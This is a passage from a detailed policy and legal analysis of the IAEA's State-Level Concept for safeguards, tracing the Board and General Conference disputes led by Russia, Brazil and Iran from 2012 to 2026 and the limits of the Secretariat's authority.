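None of these amendments would have stopped the Secretariat from using the concept. Brazil and Argentina were mainly protecting their existing position on the Additional Protocol. Iran was defending itself in an active investigation. Najafi (2013), in *Statement by Ambassador Reza Najafi*, told the Board that Iran was not a party to the protocol and had no obligation to implement it. Russia had neither concern, because it had its own protocol and, as a nuclear-weapon state, no comprehensive safeguards agreement. It made the broadest demand, that the Board, rather than the Secretariat, should decide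 the future of safeguards. At the end of 2012, Hibbs thought no other government had taken that view.

The United States, the European Union, Australia and Canada defended the concept at the Board in September 2012. According to Hibbs, these governments also draft the Board's resolutions on Iran, North Korea and Syria. That role is unlikely to have reassured those who saw the concept as a Western project. Hibbs does not list Japan among the speakers, although Japan had long wanted fewer routine inspections.

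### The 2012 request and the report of August 2013

In resolution GC(56)/RES/13, the General Conference settled on asking the Director General, Yukiya Amano, to explain to the Board how the Secretariat had devised the concept and was developing it.

Amano's 11-page answer, GOV/2013/38, is dated 12 August 2013. The Secretariat restricted its distribution, but by 29 August the legal blog Arms Control Law had posted it online in *The New IAEA State Level Safeguards Approach Report* (2013). The report covered the history of the concept, the procedure for planning inspections, and the effect on three groups of states: those without an Additional Protocol, those with a protocol but no broader conclusion, and those with both. Amano asked the Board only to take note of it.

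Many members supported the report at the September meeting, but others gave it what Laura Rockwood called a "decidedly vitriolic response". Rockwood was then a senior lawyer at the agency and about to retire. A year later, in *The IAEA's State-Level Concept and the Law of Unintended Consequences*, she described a tone of suspicion towards the Secretariat that its answers did little to change.

The Secretariat weakened its own case by explaining the concept inconsistently. People who attended told Mayhew that one senior official would say integrated safeguards and the State-Level Concept were different, while another would say they were the same. Some delegates treated "state-specific factors" and "acquisition pathways" as new terms, and others called them old practice. The Secretariat was also believed to have consulted only some governments.

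The Board eventually took note of the report and of Amano's promise to write a longer one, in consultation with members, before September 2014. The General Conference then used firmer language than in 2012, when it had "requested" a report. It recorded that the Director General "will produce" the second document for the Board's "consideration and action". It also added to its yearly resolution that safeguards should remain non-discriminatory, and stressed the difference between obligatory and voluntary measures.

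### Whether the Board had to approve the concept

At the 2012 General Conference, Russia accused the Secretariat of making decisions about safeguards "behind closed doors" and of following the conference's resolutions selectively. Grigory Berdennikov, who represented Russia on the Board, made Russia's fullest argument two years later in *Statement by the Head of the Delegation of the Russian Federation* (Berdennikov, 2014). He accepted that the Board authorises the Director General to implement a safeguards agreement by approving it, but argued that the Board and the General Conference keep the right to set the "core parameters" of implementation. He thought this right mattered more now that the Secretariat meant to tailor inspections to each country.

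The Secretariat replied that the concept stayed within its existing authority. The Board had needed to approve the Model Additional Protocol because it gave inspectors new rights, whereas the concept changed only how inspectors used the rights they already had. The Secretariat could also cite the Board's handling of integrated safeguards in 2002, when it took note of the framework and let the work go ahead.

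Experts on the agency disagree about whether the Board's taking note in 2002 amounted to approval. Mayhew writes that members usually understand taking note as approval. Rockwood calls it an acknowledgement that implies neither approval nor disapproval, yet the IAEA background note she cites for the 2002 decision has the word "Approval" in its title. In March 2015 Rafael Grossi, then Argentina's governor on the Board and later the agency's Director General, told a conference in Washington that the State-Level Concept "hasn't been approved by the board of governors," according to the transcript in the Carnegie Endowment's *The Politics of Safeguards* (2015). He thought the Secretariat had been wise to ask members only to take note.

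The critics were right that the Board had never expressly approved the concept. That did not make it unlawful. So far as Mayhew's history shows, the Board had not expressly approved the Safeguards Criteria before they were used either, and the Secretariat had written them after informal consultations. At the same conference Rockwood said that in 2002 the Secretariat had put the Board "on notice" and given members a chance to object. This is a reasonable way to supervise technical work, but it depends on members understanding what they have received. In 2012 many of them plainly did not, so Russia's complaint was justified on that point.

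### Whether the state-specific factors allow discrimination

In September 2012 Russia asked for a list of the factors the Secretariat would consider when planning inspections for a particular country. GOV/2013/38 listed six. The Secretariat promised to assess them objectively, to exclude political considerations and not to use them to "rate or grade States".

Some developing countries objected to the factor covering the technical capabilities of a state's own accounting authority, since they were the least likely to have an advanced one. One country about to move to integrated safeguards feared that it might lose its broader conclusion. These countries misread the factors, which help the Secretariat plan its work and do not set minimum standards for a country to meet. The factor they objected to was also not new, since it came from INFCIRC/153. Still, a weak authority can mean more work for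 inspectors, and Mayhew concedes that in theory the agency might be unable to reaffirm a broader conclusion in a year when it lacked the resources for that extra work.

The factors on cooperation and on past experience were harder to defend. Berdennikov called both subjective because they rest on "the judgment and opinion of the Secretariat". He also thought the wording on a country's nuclear fuel cycle "and related technical capabilities" was vague enough to cover almost anything. He wanted a complete list of what counted under each factor rather than examples.

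The Russian side's favourite example was South Korea, whose scientists had used lasers to enrich a small quantity of uranium to near weapons grade without reporting it. The Board found Iran, but not South Korea, in non-compliance for undeclared work. Anton Khlopkov, who heads a Russian research centre on nuclear policy, asked at the 2015 conference whether the agency would now treat South Korea as a normal state. Mark Goodman of the US State Department answered that the South Korean government had discovered the experiments while preparing its first declaration under the Additional Protocol and had reported them voluntarily. Rockwood added that there was no clear sign that the government had tried to hide them, whereas Iran had practised deception for 20 years.

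Those differences are relevant, and Hibbs notes that the South Korean case had nothing to do with the State-Level Concept as such. But the exchange supports part of Russia's argument. Khlopkov asked whether a country's history of cooperation would count in future, and Rockwood said it would. Secretariat staff therefore have to judge whether a government concealed something or merely discovered it late.

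The Secretariat reduced the problem by counting only conduct it could document. Jill Cooley, a former agency official whom Mayhew quotes, points out that poor cooperation does not change the paths by which a country could obtain weapons material, so it does not change the objectives of inspection. The experience factor can also be applied without political judgement. For example, the agency could not reaffirm Libya's broader conclusion for 2019 because the civil war kept inspectors away from some locations.

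One of the Secretariat's examples for the experience factor, however, was a state's record of going beyond its safeguards obligations to be more transparent, so a country could earn credit for steps it was free to refuse. A government such as Brazil's, which insists on doing only what it has agreed to, had good reason to object. None of the accounts of these debates describes the agency using the factors to favour a political friend, but the critics could not check, because states cannot read the approaches written for them.

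### Intelligence from other governments

The dispute was over who would check the information that governments gave the agency, and how. Everyone agreed that the agency could receive it. The agency's Statute invites members to share information that would help it, the Board had accepted American satellite images of North Korea in 1993, and Khlopkov said that the Soviet Union and Russia had supplied intelligence themselves.

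Berdennikov complained that members were supposed to "simply trust the Secretariat's choice of information". He said that false allegations were common in international politics and sometimes affected decisions about war and peace, and that intelligence services might use inspectors to test their own findings. He asked that the Secretariat disclose the origin of any information that did not come from its own inspections and defend it before the Board. He also asked that it use information from third parties only if they had provided it officially and openly.

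The agency's defenders made three replies. They said that intelligence is a very small part of the information the Secretariat uses, most of which comes from states' declarations and from inspections. They pointed out that in the weeks before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the agency determined that documents it had received about Iraq's nuclear programme were fakes. And Mayhew argues that an allegation is useful only if it identifies a place that inspectors can visit to check it.

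The 2003 episode is good evidence that the agency does not accept intelligence uncritically. The other replies are weaker. A single image can determine where inspectors go, even if it is a small share of the total, and Amano said in 2019 that outside information had led the agency to raise questions with several countries. Inspectors can settle the matter with a visit only if the government allows one, and Syria refused further visits after 2008.

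None of these replies addresses a difficulty Khlopkov raised, that states may give the agency only part of what they know. He said his own files held more information on Iran, all from open sources, than the Secretariat had published in its November 2011 report. He also claimed to know of two countries that had contributed to that report while holding back other information. He did not name them, so nobody can verify the claim. The general point is still sound, because the agency can test whether a document is genuine but has much less chance of discovering what the provider left out.

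Russia's concern about intelligence was therefore well founded, but requiring the Secretariat to name its sources to the Board's 35 governments would have had serious drawbacks. A company that reports suspicious orders in confidence might stop doing so if it would be named. A state under investigation would also learn how it had been found out. Disclosure can work when the provider consents, as the United States did over North Korea, but requiring it every time would mostly have protected states with something to hide.

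### Judgement in place of material accountancy

Berdennikov praised the older system because it set inspections in advance, based on the amount and type of nuclear material and the number and type of facilities. He considered such a system resistant to politics "by nature". Other governments asked what would happen to the Safeguards Criteria.

GOV/2013/38 had already answered much of this. It said that accounting for nuclear material would remain "the primary basis" for concluding that a state had not diverted what it declared. In countries without a broader conclusion, the Criteria would still be the main guide to inspections at declared facilities. If such a country also had no Additional Protocol, the IAEA did not expect the effort at those facilities to change from year to year. The Secretariat would stop using the Criteria to set the amount of inspection only in countries with the broader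 conclusion.

Judgement would have the most influence in countries such as Australia and Canada, whose governments supported the concept and had the most to gain from it. Anyone who feared that the IAEA would replace measurements with subjective judgement in Brazil, Egypt or Iran had misread the plan.

Arms Control Law's *Supplementary Document to the IAEA DG's 2013 Report* (2014) made a related charge, that the agency would pay less attention to "good states" and concentrate on "suspect states", assuming their guilt while it followed up every conceivable route to a weapon. The post was right that the agency would search along every plausible path in countries without a broader conclusion. But countries lacked that conclusion because they had no protocol or because the agency had not finished its evaluation, and the Secretariat did not have to suspect them of anything. The Criteria had been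 no more lenient, since under them the agency assumed the worst about every country's skills.

At the 2015 conference Goodman, who supported the concept, asked how the agency would notice if a flexible system with no fixed criteria became too weak to detect anything. Rockwood admitted that subjectivity was a risk. She saw no way to avoid it except by returning to a purely quantitative checklist, and she thought members were entitled to know how officials reached their judgements. Khlopkov largely agreed. He said a system built only on mathematics and physics would be perfect, but he knew of no practical proposal for one. He also saw no reason for very frequent visits to a country with a good record and no enrichment or reprocessing, such as the Czech Republic.

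### Whether obligations would grow without consent

Several governments suspected that the concept was a "back door" to the Additional Protocol. Hibbs reports hearing the argument in 2012 that the Secretariat would stop trying to persuade every country to sign a protocol and would instead gain wider access by extending its new method to countries that had not signed.

Rockwood called this a "mischief question". The Secretariat could not demand a description of every building on a site from a country without a protocol, whatever method it used to plan inspections. Khlopkov also thought that a country's obligations depended on the agreements it had in force. The Secretariat said in 2013 that it could not give credible assurance about undeclared activities in a country without a protocol. That would make little sense if it had found another way to obtain the powers a protocol gives it.

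The objection was therefore wrong about legal obligations, but the practical burden on a country could grow. Under GOV/2013/38, the agency could follow up an unexplained finding by increasing its activities within the limits of the comprehensive agreement, and those limits often allow many more inspections than it normally makes. Rockwood herself said in 2015 that the next step was to see whether the agency could "do something better" in states without an Additional Protocol, though she was thinking mainly of saving money.

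Berdennikov wanted a special procedure to protect these countries from an "endless quest" for undeclared activities. The Secretariat would first ask the state to explain. If the explanation was unsatisfactory, the Secretariat would report to the Board, which would decide what to do. This procedure would have the advantage of a clear end point. But it would also give the Board control over steps that the agreements already allow the agency to take by itself, including requesting a special inspection. It would also give a suspected state time to lobby its friends.

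Some governments went much further and denied that the agency could look for undeclared material under a comprehensive agreement. Rockwood, who does not name them, considered this the most dangerous result of the debate because it would undo what the Board had accepted after Iraq. These governments argued that the Board's decisions of 1991 to 1993 applied only to particular countries, or that a chair's summary was not a formal decision. In a subtler version of the argument, the agency could follow up signs of secret work but not search for them.

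She answered that all comprehensive agreements are the same in substance, and that the Board had even used a chair's summary to find states in non-compliance. The negotiators of INFCIRC/153 had also rejected a proposal to confine inspections to "the material reported upon by the state concerned". She countered the idea that inspectors should wait for signs to appear with Blix's story of the man who looks for his lost key under a street lamp because the light is better there. Her case on this point is very strong, because the Board had settled the question twenty years earlier and the State-Level Concept did not change the answer.

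### Why Russia objected

Rockwood found Russia's opposition surprising because Russia had supported the early reporting of new plants in 1992 and had later brought an Additional Protocol into force, and because the concept, as Amano described it, applied only to countries with comprehensive agreements.

Hibbs held some three dozen conversations and interviews about the dispute in 2012, and most of those he asked thought that Russia's real quarrel was with the United States. They mentioned Russia's fear of encirclement by the intelligence services of America and its allies, and the chance that the United States might one day use an IAEA finding to justify an attack. Others cited grievances that had little to do with inspections, such as the American withdrawal from the treaty limiting missile defences. From September onwards the Russian government told Hibbs that it did not want to discuss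 the subject, so his political explanation consists largely of what other people believed. He also listed several objections about safeguards.

Rockwood wrote in 2014 that the reasons for the objections were "not entirely apparent", and a year later she said that some of the challenges to the agency's authority were not made in good faith. She also said the Secretariat should have begun consulting governments much earlier, as it had for Programme 93+2, starting with those it knew to be suspicious. She had worked in the agency's legal office from 1985 to 2013 and was defending reforms she had helped to create, so her criticism of the Secretariat deserves more weight than her suspicion of the objectors.

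Khlopkov, who stressed that he had never worked for the Russian government, denied that Russia opposed the concept in general. He pointed to the November 2011 report on Iran and the no-fly zone over Libya. He said there was strong concern in Russia after Libya that governments could misuse the decisions of international organisations. He said both events happened in the year before Russia spoke out, but the Security Council had authorised the no-fly zone in March 2011, 15 months before the June meeting.

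Khlopkov and Hibbs both suggest that Russia feared Western governments would use the agency's findings against other states, and this explanation fits the evidence best. It accounts for the timing of Russia's objections and for their focus on outside information and the powers of the Board, where Russia has a seat. It does not fully explain why Russia was so persistent over details. Trevor Findlay, a Harvard researcher who had watched the Russian delegation at a safeguards symposium, said that the delegation had criticised the Secretariat's paper "almost to death".

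Berdennikov's requests in October 2014 were those of a government seeking conditions, although the behaviour described above could suggest a wish to obstruct. He wanted named sources, a complete list of factors and regular reports to the Board. He called Amano's second report "a good working basis" and accepted that the Secretariat should start by updating the approaches for the 53 states that already had them.

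## How the dispute was settled and what has happened since

The Secretariat spent most of a year answering the critics of the State-Level Concept. On 8 November 2013 it sent every member state a note listing eight subjects it thought their questions covered, and invited written comments on anything it had missed. Amano repeated the invitation when the Board met that month. Between January and July 2014 officials held six technical meetings with member states and posted their presentations on the agency's website for governments.

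These consultations led to a supplementary document, GOV/2014/41, in August 2014. It ran to about 60 pages, compared with 11 for the 2013 report, and included a glossary that governments had requested. Governments had also asked how the concept applied to countries with item-specific or voluntary offer agreements, and the Secretariat answered that it covered them too, within the limits of those agreements. Russia was therefore discussing a method that inspectors could use at selected Russian facilities, although little would change there.

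Officials also said they wanted to plan inspections differently because the agency's workload had grown faster than its resources. According to the IAEA, the amount of nuclear material under safeguards had grown by 14 per cent in five years, and the agency had 136 more facilities and other locations to cover.

### Old promises and new ones

Some of the Secretariat's main assurances described what it already did, while others committed it to something new:

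| Assurance | Existing practice | What was new |
|---|---|---|
| No new rights or obligations, and no new interpretation of existing ones | The agreements already set these limits | Nothing, except a written promise that governments could quote |
| Accountancy stays at the core of safeguards | Inspectors already relied on it to verify declared material | Nothing |
| Only six state-specific factors | The Secretariat had long used such factors, but less systematically | A closed list |
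| Consultation with the state | The agency already consulted states about inspections | An explicit promise to consult while writing and applying the state-level approach |
| The same procedures for all states with the same type of agreement | The Safeguards Criteria set the same tasks for similar facilities | Uniform procedures for writing approaches, whose results can differ |
| Continued reporting to the Board | The Board received a yearly safeguards report | A promise to report on the progress of the concept itself |

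The first assurance was probably the easiest to agree on, because the two sides could interpret it differently. Governments that denied the agency's right to look for undeclared material under a comprehensive agreement could take it to mean that inspectors would not start doing so. The Secretariat believed it already had this right, so it could give the assurance and continue as before.

The assurance about procedures met only part of Russia's concern. In *Statement by Russian Representative to the IAEA Grigory Berdennikov* (2014), the Russian governor praised the older system as "universal" because facilities of the same type faced the same requirements in all states with the same legal obligations. The Secretariat was now offering the same method of analysis for every state, which could lead to 12 visits a year in one country and five in another. Governments could check for equal treatment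 under the older system by comparing inspection schedules, but now they would need to see how the Secretariat had analysed each country, and the state-level approaches are confidential.

The Secretariat also said that it did not aim to shift inspection effort from one group of states to another. This addressed the fear that countries without an Additional Protocol would be inspected more as others were inspected less, but it did not rule out a change in their share of all inspections. Suppose the agency makes 100 inspections in countries with the broader conclusion and 100 in the rest. If it cuts the first figure to 70, the other countries' share rises from 50 to 59 per cent, even though they receive no extra inspections.

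### The Board's decision of September 2014

The Board took note of the new document and of Amano's intention to keep members informed, as the Secretariat had recommended, in September, the week before the General Conference. Amano and the head of the safeguards department also gave assurances in person, and South Africa's delegate later said that the chair had included those assurances in his conclusions.

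The decision took the same form as the one in 2013, and the Board had still not expressly approved the concept. But governments now had a detailed set of commitments on record, which South Africa called a point of reference in case of any inconsistency. Russia's delegate argued that taking note of a document "implied neither approval nor disapproval", so members should put the important principles into a General Conference resolution.

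In the conference's general debate on 23 September, Belarus welcomed the consultations but insisted that the agency's governing bodies review any substantive change in how the Secretariat applied safeguards. Spain supported the concept as "an essential measure", according to the IAEA's *Plenary Record of the Fourth Meeting* (2015).

### Bargaining over the 2014 resolution

The next day Russia proposed adding 16 paragraphs to the yearly safeguards resolution and rewriting an existing one, according to the IAEA's *Committee of the Whole Record of the Fourth Meeting* (2015). Many of the additions came almost word for word from the Secretariat's GOV/2014/41, which made them awkward for the concept's supporters to oppose. Others changed the Secretariat's wording or went well beyond it.

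Russia's paragraph on accountancy left out a qualification. The Secretariat had described accountancy as the primary basis for concluding that a state had not diverted its declared material, but Russia's version made it the primary basis "for drawing conclusions" in general. Material accounts cannot reveal a plant that a state never declared, so this wording could have cast doubt on the agency's conclusions about undeclared activities. Australia rejected it. Canada proposed restoring the missing words, and a senior safeguards official confirmed that Canada's version matched the Secretariat's document. The conference adopted neither version.

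Delegations also disagreed about the status of GOV/2014/41. Russia wanted Amano to base another report on it, which the Board would receive for "consideration and action" before the 2015 conference. This would have kept the whole concept under negotiation for another year. The United States objected that the Board had not agreed to any such document or deadline, and South Korea saw no need for one. Brazil wanted the resolution to describe the document as part of a continuing process of consultation, "not the end".

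The final preamble called GOV/2014/41 "the reference point", which let the Secretariat treat the document as settled guidance, and "part of the continuing process of consultations", which let its critics keep asking questions.

Russia's most ambitious proposal concerned states without an Additional Protocol. If the Secretariat found that such a state had not cooperated over signs of undeclared activities, the Secretariat would have to describe its information to the Board and defend it in open discussion. The Russian delegate argued that the Secretariat could not intensify its safeguards effort in these cases and had to refer them to the Board. The United States replied that the demand for information went beyond what the Board had discussed. Australia and Spain were willing to consider proposals that matched the Secretariat's document, but nothing that went further. The conference adopted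 neither this procedure nor Russia's proposal to keep weapons design out of path analysis, although the Secretariat already left it out in practice.

Brazil had more success with its effort to stress the importance of the Secretariat acting in "strict accordance" with each safeguards agreement. Australia complained that this sounded like an accusation. The sponsors changed the wording to recognise the importance of the agency "continuing" to act in accordance with the agreements, which kept the principle without implying wrongdoing.

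Brazil also proposed listing eight of the Secretariat's assurances. Britain called a list repetitive and controversial, but the sponsors eventually accepted a shorter one. In the adopted text, the IAEA's *Renforcement de l’efficacité et amélioration de l’efficience des garanties de l’Agence* (2014), the conference welcomed five assurances:

- The concept creates no new rights or obligations and does not change the interpretation of existing ones.
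- It applies to all states, but strictly within the scope of each state's agreement.
- It does not replace the Additional Protocol, and the agency may not use it to get the information and access that a protocol provides.
- The Secretariat must consult the state or regional authority closely when it develops and applies a state-level approach, particularly on work in the field.
- The agency uses safeguards information about a state only to carry out its agreement with that state.

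The conference did not specifically list four of Brazil's items: that states would not have to provide additional information, that accountancy would stay at the core, that routine inspections would stay at the necessary minimum, and that path analysis would not judge a state's intentions. The Secretariat had nevertheless promised all four to the Board.

### The last day of the conference

Negotiators worked until midnight on Thursday 25 September and returned the next morning. Shortly before one o'clock on Friday, Austria introduced a new draft on behalf of the sponsors. Russia said the draft did not reflect its stated views or proposed amendments, according to the IAEA's *Committee of the Whole Record of the Seventh Meeting* (2015).

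The committee met again at 3.05 p.m. and adjourned three times for private talks. Austria warned that the resolution seemed less important to some governments than to others. At 6.25 p.m. it presented another version, which added a paragraph containing probably the most important concession to Russia. The paragraph required close consultation on state-level approaches and "agreement by the State concerned on practical arrangements" for measures in the field, if these were not already in place. The Russian delegate then said that the additions reflected a "fundamental understanding" between member states, according to the IAEA's *Committee of the Whole Record of the Eighth Meeting* (2015).

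This paragraph went further than the Secretariat's promise, which was only to consult. A reluctant government could use it to delay a new camera system by arguing over where to install the equipment. But the paragraph did not give states a veto over the approach itself or over the analysis that officials do in Vienna. The Secretariat lost little, because it already needed a state's cooperation for most practical matters.

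India then asked for a guarantee about the use of safeguards information, and France drafted the wording that became the fifth assurance. An hour after the committee finished, the full conference voted on one paragraph, which urged countries to bring comprehensive safeguards agreements into force and did not concern the State-Level Concept. Only Pakistan voted against it, while 106 countries voted in favour and four abstained, according to the IAEA's *Plenary Record of the Ninth Meeting* (2014). The conference adopted the resolution as a whole without a vote.

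### Russia's rival draft in 2018

After the dispute was settled, the Secretariat finished updating its 53 existing approaches in 2016 and began writing approaches for other countries. In 2016 and 2017 the General Conference asked for a report on what the Secretariat had learned from the first group. The dispute resumed when the Board discussed that report, GOV/2018/20, in September 2018.

By custom, the European Union drafts the safeguards resolution and other governments negotiate changes. This time Russia also submitted a complete draft. Most of it was the same as the EU's, and the main disagreement was over paragraph 30, on state-level approaches. Russia wanted the paragraph to give the Secretariat specific instructions on further reporting. The EU first planned to omit the paragraph, then included a short "placeholder" while talks continued.

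Russia called state-level approaches some of the "most revolutionary innovations" in safeguards since the Model Additional Protocol. Its delegate said the report GOV/2018/20 was late and of poor quality, and complained that some Board members had wanted to note it without debate. Cuba said the report left legitimate questions unanswered. Brazil criticised the EU for holding too few meetings and ignoring proposals that had some support, according to the IAEA's *Committee of the Whole Record of the Second Meeting* (2018).

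Australia and Germany answered that the concept was part of the normal development of safeguards. Australia added that the Secretariat needed neither new legal authority nor the Board's specific approval, and warned members against managing the Secretariat's work too closely. Syria's delegate rightly noted that the individual measures had existed for some time, but their extension to all member states was recent. Many of the countries where the concept had not yet been applied had no Additional Protocol, so experience with the first 53 countries was a poor guide to how it would work there.

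Britain thought it would take several years to gain enough experience for another report, and that confidentiality ruled out the detail Russia wanted. Both points were reasonable, but they left the Board with little information while the Secretariat wrote most of the remaining approaches. By the end of 2018, the Secretariat had approaches for 130 states.

Iran asked why the General Conference was discussing state-level approaches at all if they were purely internal. It had also heard suggestions that a state could break its safeguards obligations by failing to implement one. The Secretariat replied that only the safeguards agreement and its Subsidiary Arrangements governed what happened under a comprehensive agreement, and that an approach was internal because it described how the agency would do its own work. Iran accepted this as confirmation that an approach was not a legal obligation,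 according to the IAEA's *Committee of the Whole Record of the Seventh Meeting* (2019).

The compromise called for the Director General to give the Board "additional timely reports" as the Secretariat gained experience, which the committee added were "for discussion by Member States". The committee also noted that approaches for further states would require close coordination and consultation. Russia had secured a commitment to more reports, but without a deadline, although Belarus had wanted the next one before the 2019 conference.

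Even this agreement nearly failed when China insisted, for what its delegate called political reasons, that the text mention "bilateral" safeguards agreements. The committee spent much of a meeting that lasted more than two and a half hours finding a phrase that also covered agreements with several parties, such as the one with Euratom. The EU gave up its other additions to the resolution, mainly on national support programmes, advisory missions and a safeguards symposium, to make a deal possible. The committee recommended the 2017 text with updates and the new paragraph 30.

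### From 2018 to 2026

Progress slowed after 2018. The Secretariat had state-level approaches for 133 states at the end of 2022, three more than four years earlier. The IAEA reported 63 states with a broader conclusion for 2013, and the number rose to 75 for 2025.

In 2023 governments were still arguing about phrases from the 2014 resolution. Iran wanted to delete the words that called GOV/2014/41 "the reference point", because members held different views on it. Sweden opposed the deletion, supported by eight countries including the United States, Germany and Argentina, which had asked for further assurances in 2014. Russia proposed saying that the document "remains" the reference point, according to the IAEA's *Committee of the Whole Record of the Second Meeting* (2023).

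Russia's position makes sense if it had come to see the document as a limit on the Secretariat, because without an agreed reference point, critics would find it harder to show that officials had departed from their promises. The chair asked how important the document was to the Secretariat. A senior official called it an important reference and said that his division had improved its internal procedures but the concept itself had not changed. That is reassuring about states' rights, but a government might also want to know about changes in procedure, since they can affect how many inspections it receives. Russia, supported by Brazil, then said that the Secretariat's report on the concept needed an update.

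At the same meeting, Russia tried to strengthen another sentence from 2014, in which the conference noted that the agency "makes every effort" to be efficient without making safeguards less effective. Russia first proposed "shall make", then "makes and shall continue to make". Italy accepted the second version, and Britain, France and the United States were willing to consider it. The United States and Germany said they did not want to micromanage the agency.

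Iran also questioned whether the Board's 1997 rules on confidential safeguards information still suited modern technology. The Secretariat replied that the overall system did not need updating, that it constantly adapted its computer security, and that it kept the most sensitive information on a network not connected to the internet. The question mattered for the State-Level Concept because the Secretariat collects all its information about a country in one place for evaluation, so a single leak could do more harm.

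The critics have not reversed the Board's earlier decisions on undeclared material. In a 2024 resolution, the conference again noted that safeguards under comprehensive agreements should be designed to verify that a state's declarations are both correct and complete.

According to Russia's mission in Vienna, the General Conference adopted none of its five customary resolutions in 2026, which normally include one on safeguards. The Secretariat's assurances remained in place because it had given them to the Board, which had taken note of them. But the conference missed its yearly chance to repeat them and press for more reports. The Board's votes on Iran that year did not concern how inspections are planned.

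The settlement has held in that the Secretariat kept using the concept and governments kept returning to the 2014 document when they disagreed. In 2018 Russia complained about poor reports and a lack of dialogue. Neither Russia nor Brazil told the committee that inspectors had used a state-level approach to demand something outside a country's agreement.

At the end of 2019 the Secretariat still had no state-level approaches for Brazil, Argentina and Iran, three of the governments that had pressed hardest for assurances. The promises about consultation and equal treatment would matter most there, because the Secretariat would be tailoring inspections for governments that had not accepted wider access.

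## What the Secretariat may change alone and what the Board must decide

Russia and the Secretariat never agreed on whether the State-Level Concept needed the Board's approval. Russia can cite the Statute, which puts the Director General under the Board, while the Secretariat can cite the Board-approved safeguards agreements, which leave many decisions about inspections to the agency.

### The Board's powers under the Statute

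The IAEA's Statute gives the Board authority to carry out the agency's functions, subject to its responsibilities to the General Conference. The Board appoints the Director General for four years, with the Conference's approval. The Director General is "under the authority of and subject to the control of" the Board and must follow the regulations it adopts. A majority of governors could therefore order the Secretariat to stop using a technique, provided the agency could still meet its obligations under safeguards agreements.

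A single government cannot give such an order. The staff may not take instructions from anyone outside the agency, and members promise not to try to influence them. A governor who dislikes a new method therefore has to win over other governors.

The Board can also constrain the Secretariat through the budget, which needs a two-thirds majority in both the Board and the General Conference. An expensive method therefore needs wider support than one the Secretariat can pay for from existing funds. At the Carnegie Endowment conference in 2015, Grossi said that monitoring the interim nuclear deal with Iran had cost about €10 million on top of earlier spending. He did not expect members to accept a regular budget large enough to cover the increases a full agreement would bring.

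The Statute's article on safeguards gives inspectors wider access than the agreements do. It provides for "access at all times to all places and data", and to anyone whose job involves safeguarded items. But these rights apply only to the extent relevant to the arrangement concerned, and the agency must respect states' sovereign rights, subject to the Statute and its agreements with them. The most natural reading is that a state that accepted the narrower access in INFCIRC/153 does not have to grant the wider access in the Statute.

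### What the agreements leave to the agency

Under the IAEA's INFCIRC/153, several technical decisions belong to the agency:

- It uses design information to draw the material balance areas and select the strategic points.
- It chooses the combination of seals, cameras and other surveillance methods for a facility.
- It re-examines these choices when safeguards technology, operating conditions or its own experience changes.
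- It may use "other objective methods" that have proved technically feasible, the clause that let inspectors take swipe samples.

Under the model safeguards agreement, the agency must also take full account of technological developments. Article 6 of Iran's agreement, in the text the IAEA circulated, makes this clause binding. A government that signs such an agreement consents in advance to some changes in inspection methods.

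Other steps need the state's cooperation each time. The state must consent to each inspector the agency proposes, and if it objects, the agency must suggest someone else. Only repeated refusals that impede inspections go to the Board. Inspectors can install their own equipment or put seals on containers only if the state has agreed and the Subsidiary Arrangements provide for it. The Secretariat can therefore decide alone that a plant needs a new type of camera, but it cannot install one without the state's agreement.

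Both parties must consent to a change in the agreement itself, although an agreement may include a simpler procedure for amending its technical half. Each comprehensive agreement is a separate treaty, so a uniform amendment would need the consent of all 182 states that have one. The Board cannot consent for them, even by a unanimous vote.

### When technology changes what a clause covers

The Secretariat can sometimes increase what a state must report without amending the state's safeguards agreement. Under paragraph 34(c) of INFCIRC/153, full safeguards start when material is pure enough to be made into fuel or enriched. The paragraph gives no figure for purity, so the agency has to judge which products qualify.

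At the 2015 conference, a researcher from the Danish Institute for International Studies said that two of the agency's internal policy papers had moved the starting point of full safeguards to earlier stages of uranium processing. She asked why the papers were not public, since a country new to the industry could not learn from the agreement alone when full safeguards would begin. Rockwood replied that the definition had stayed the same but the technology had changed. She said that if companies advertise uranium concentrate that a fuel plant can use directly, it now meets the definition. Rockwood also said that commercial standards were not a safe guide, because a government determined to build a weapon might accept less pure material and damage to its centrifuges.

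Rockwood's reading is sound, because the clause depends on what the material is suitable for. Iraq's unreported concentrate also shows why the early stages matter. The Secretariat has created no new duties, but for a uranium producer the effect resembles one, since material that once required only a notice of export or import now comes under full accounting and inspection. Rockwood did not know why the policy papers were secret and thought the Secretariat would have to be clearer.

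### Approve, endorse, request or take note

The Board uses different verbs for different degrees of commitment. The IAEA's 2013 report on the State-Level Concept gives the Board's action at each step of the reforms since 1991, so the verbs are easy to compare.

When the Board approves a safeguards agreement, it commits the agency to a treaty and authorises the Director General to carry it out. The Board also approves model texts, as it did with the Additional Protocol in 1997 and small quantities protocols in 2005. The Secretariat must follow these texts in its negotiations, but they do not bind states that already have an agreement.

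When the Board reaffirms a right, as it did with special inspections in 1992, it makes the right harder to deny because the agency can cite its governing body's reading of the text, but it creates no new power. An endorsement can be vaguer, as when the Board endorsed only the "general direction" of Programme 93+2.

A Board request to the Director General is close to an order, since he works under the Board's control. In a resolution on Iran (IAEA, 2025), the Board "requests" him to report on the locations, quantities, chemical forms and enrichment levels of the country's uranium, and on its centrifuges. The Board only "urges" Iran to provide the information. The milder verb doesn't weaken Iran's legal duty, which comes from its safeguards agreement and from Security Council resolutions.

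Taking note commits the Board least. Supporters can treat the outcome as permission, and opponents can say they approved nothing.

### Whether taking note authorises anything

The former official who spoke to PNNL said that the Board approved none of the measures when it took note of the report on Programme 93+2 in March 1995. But when it took note of Blix's plan for Part 1 that June, the official said, it was "in effect approving it".

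The explanation is probably what members had in front of them. The March report analysed measures and made no proposals, whereas in June members knew that inspectors would start work unless someone stopped them. The 2014 decision falls somewhere between the two, because the document the IAEA submitted contained the plan to write state-level approaches for all states, but the recommended decision did not mention it.

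Taking note probably adds little legal authority. The Director General can already use any method an agreement allows, because the Board authorized him to carry out the agreement when it approved it. If the agreement does not allow a method, the Board cannot authorize it, even by express approval, because the state has not consented.

When a safeguards agreement is unclear, it can matter that the Board has accepted an inspection method in practice. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the way the parties apply a treaty can be evidence of its meaning if it shows that they agree on that meaning. If the Board knows about a method and lets it continue, this provides some of that evidence on the agency's side. The state's own conduct must provide the rest, for example if it lets inspectors take swipe samples for years without protest.

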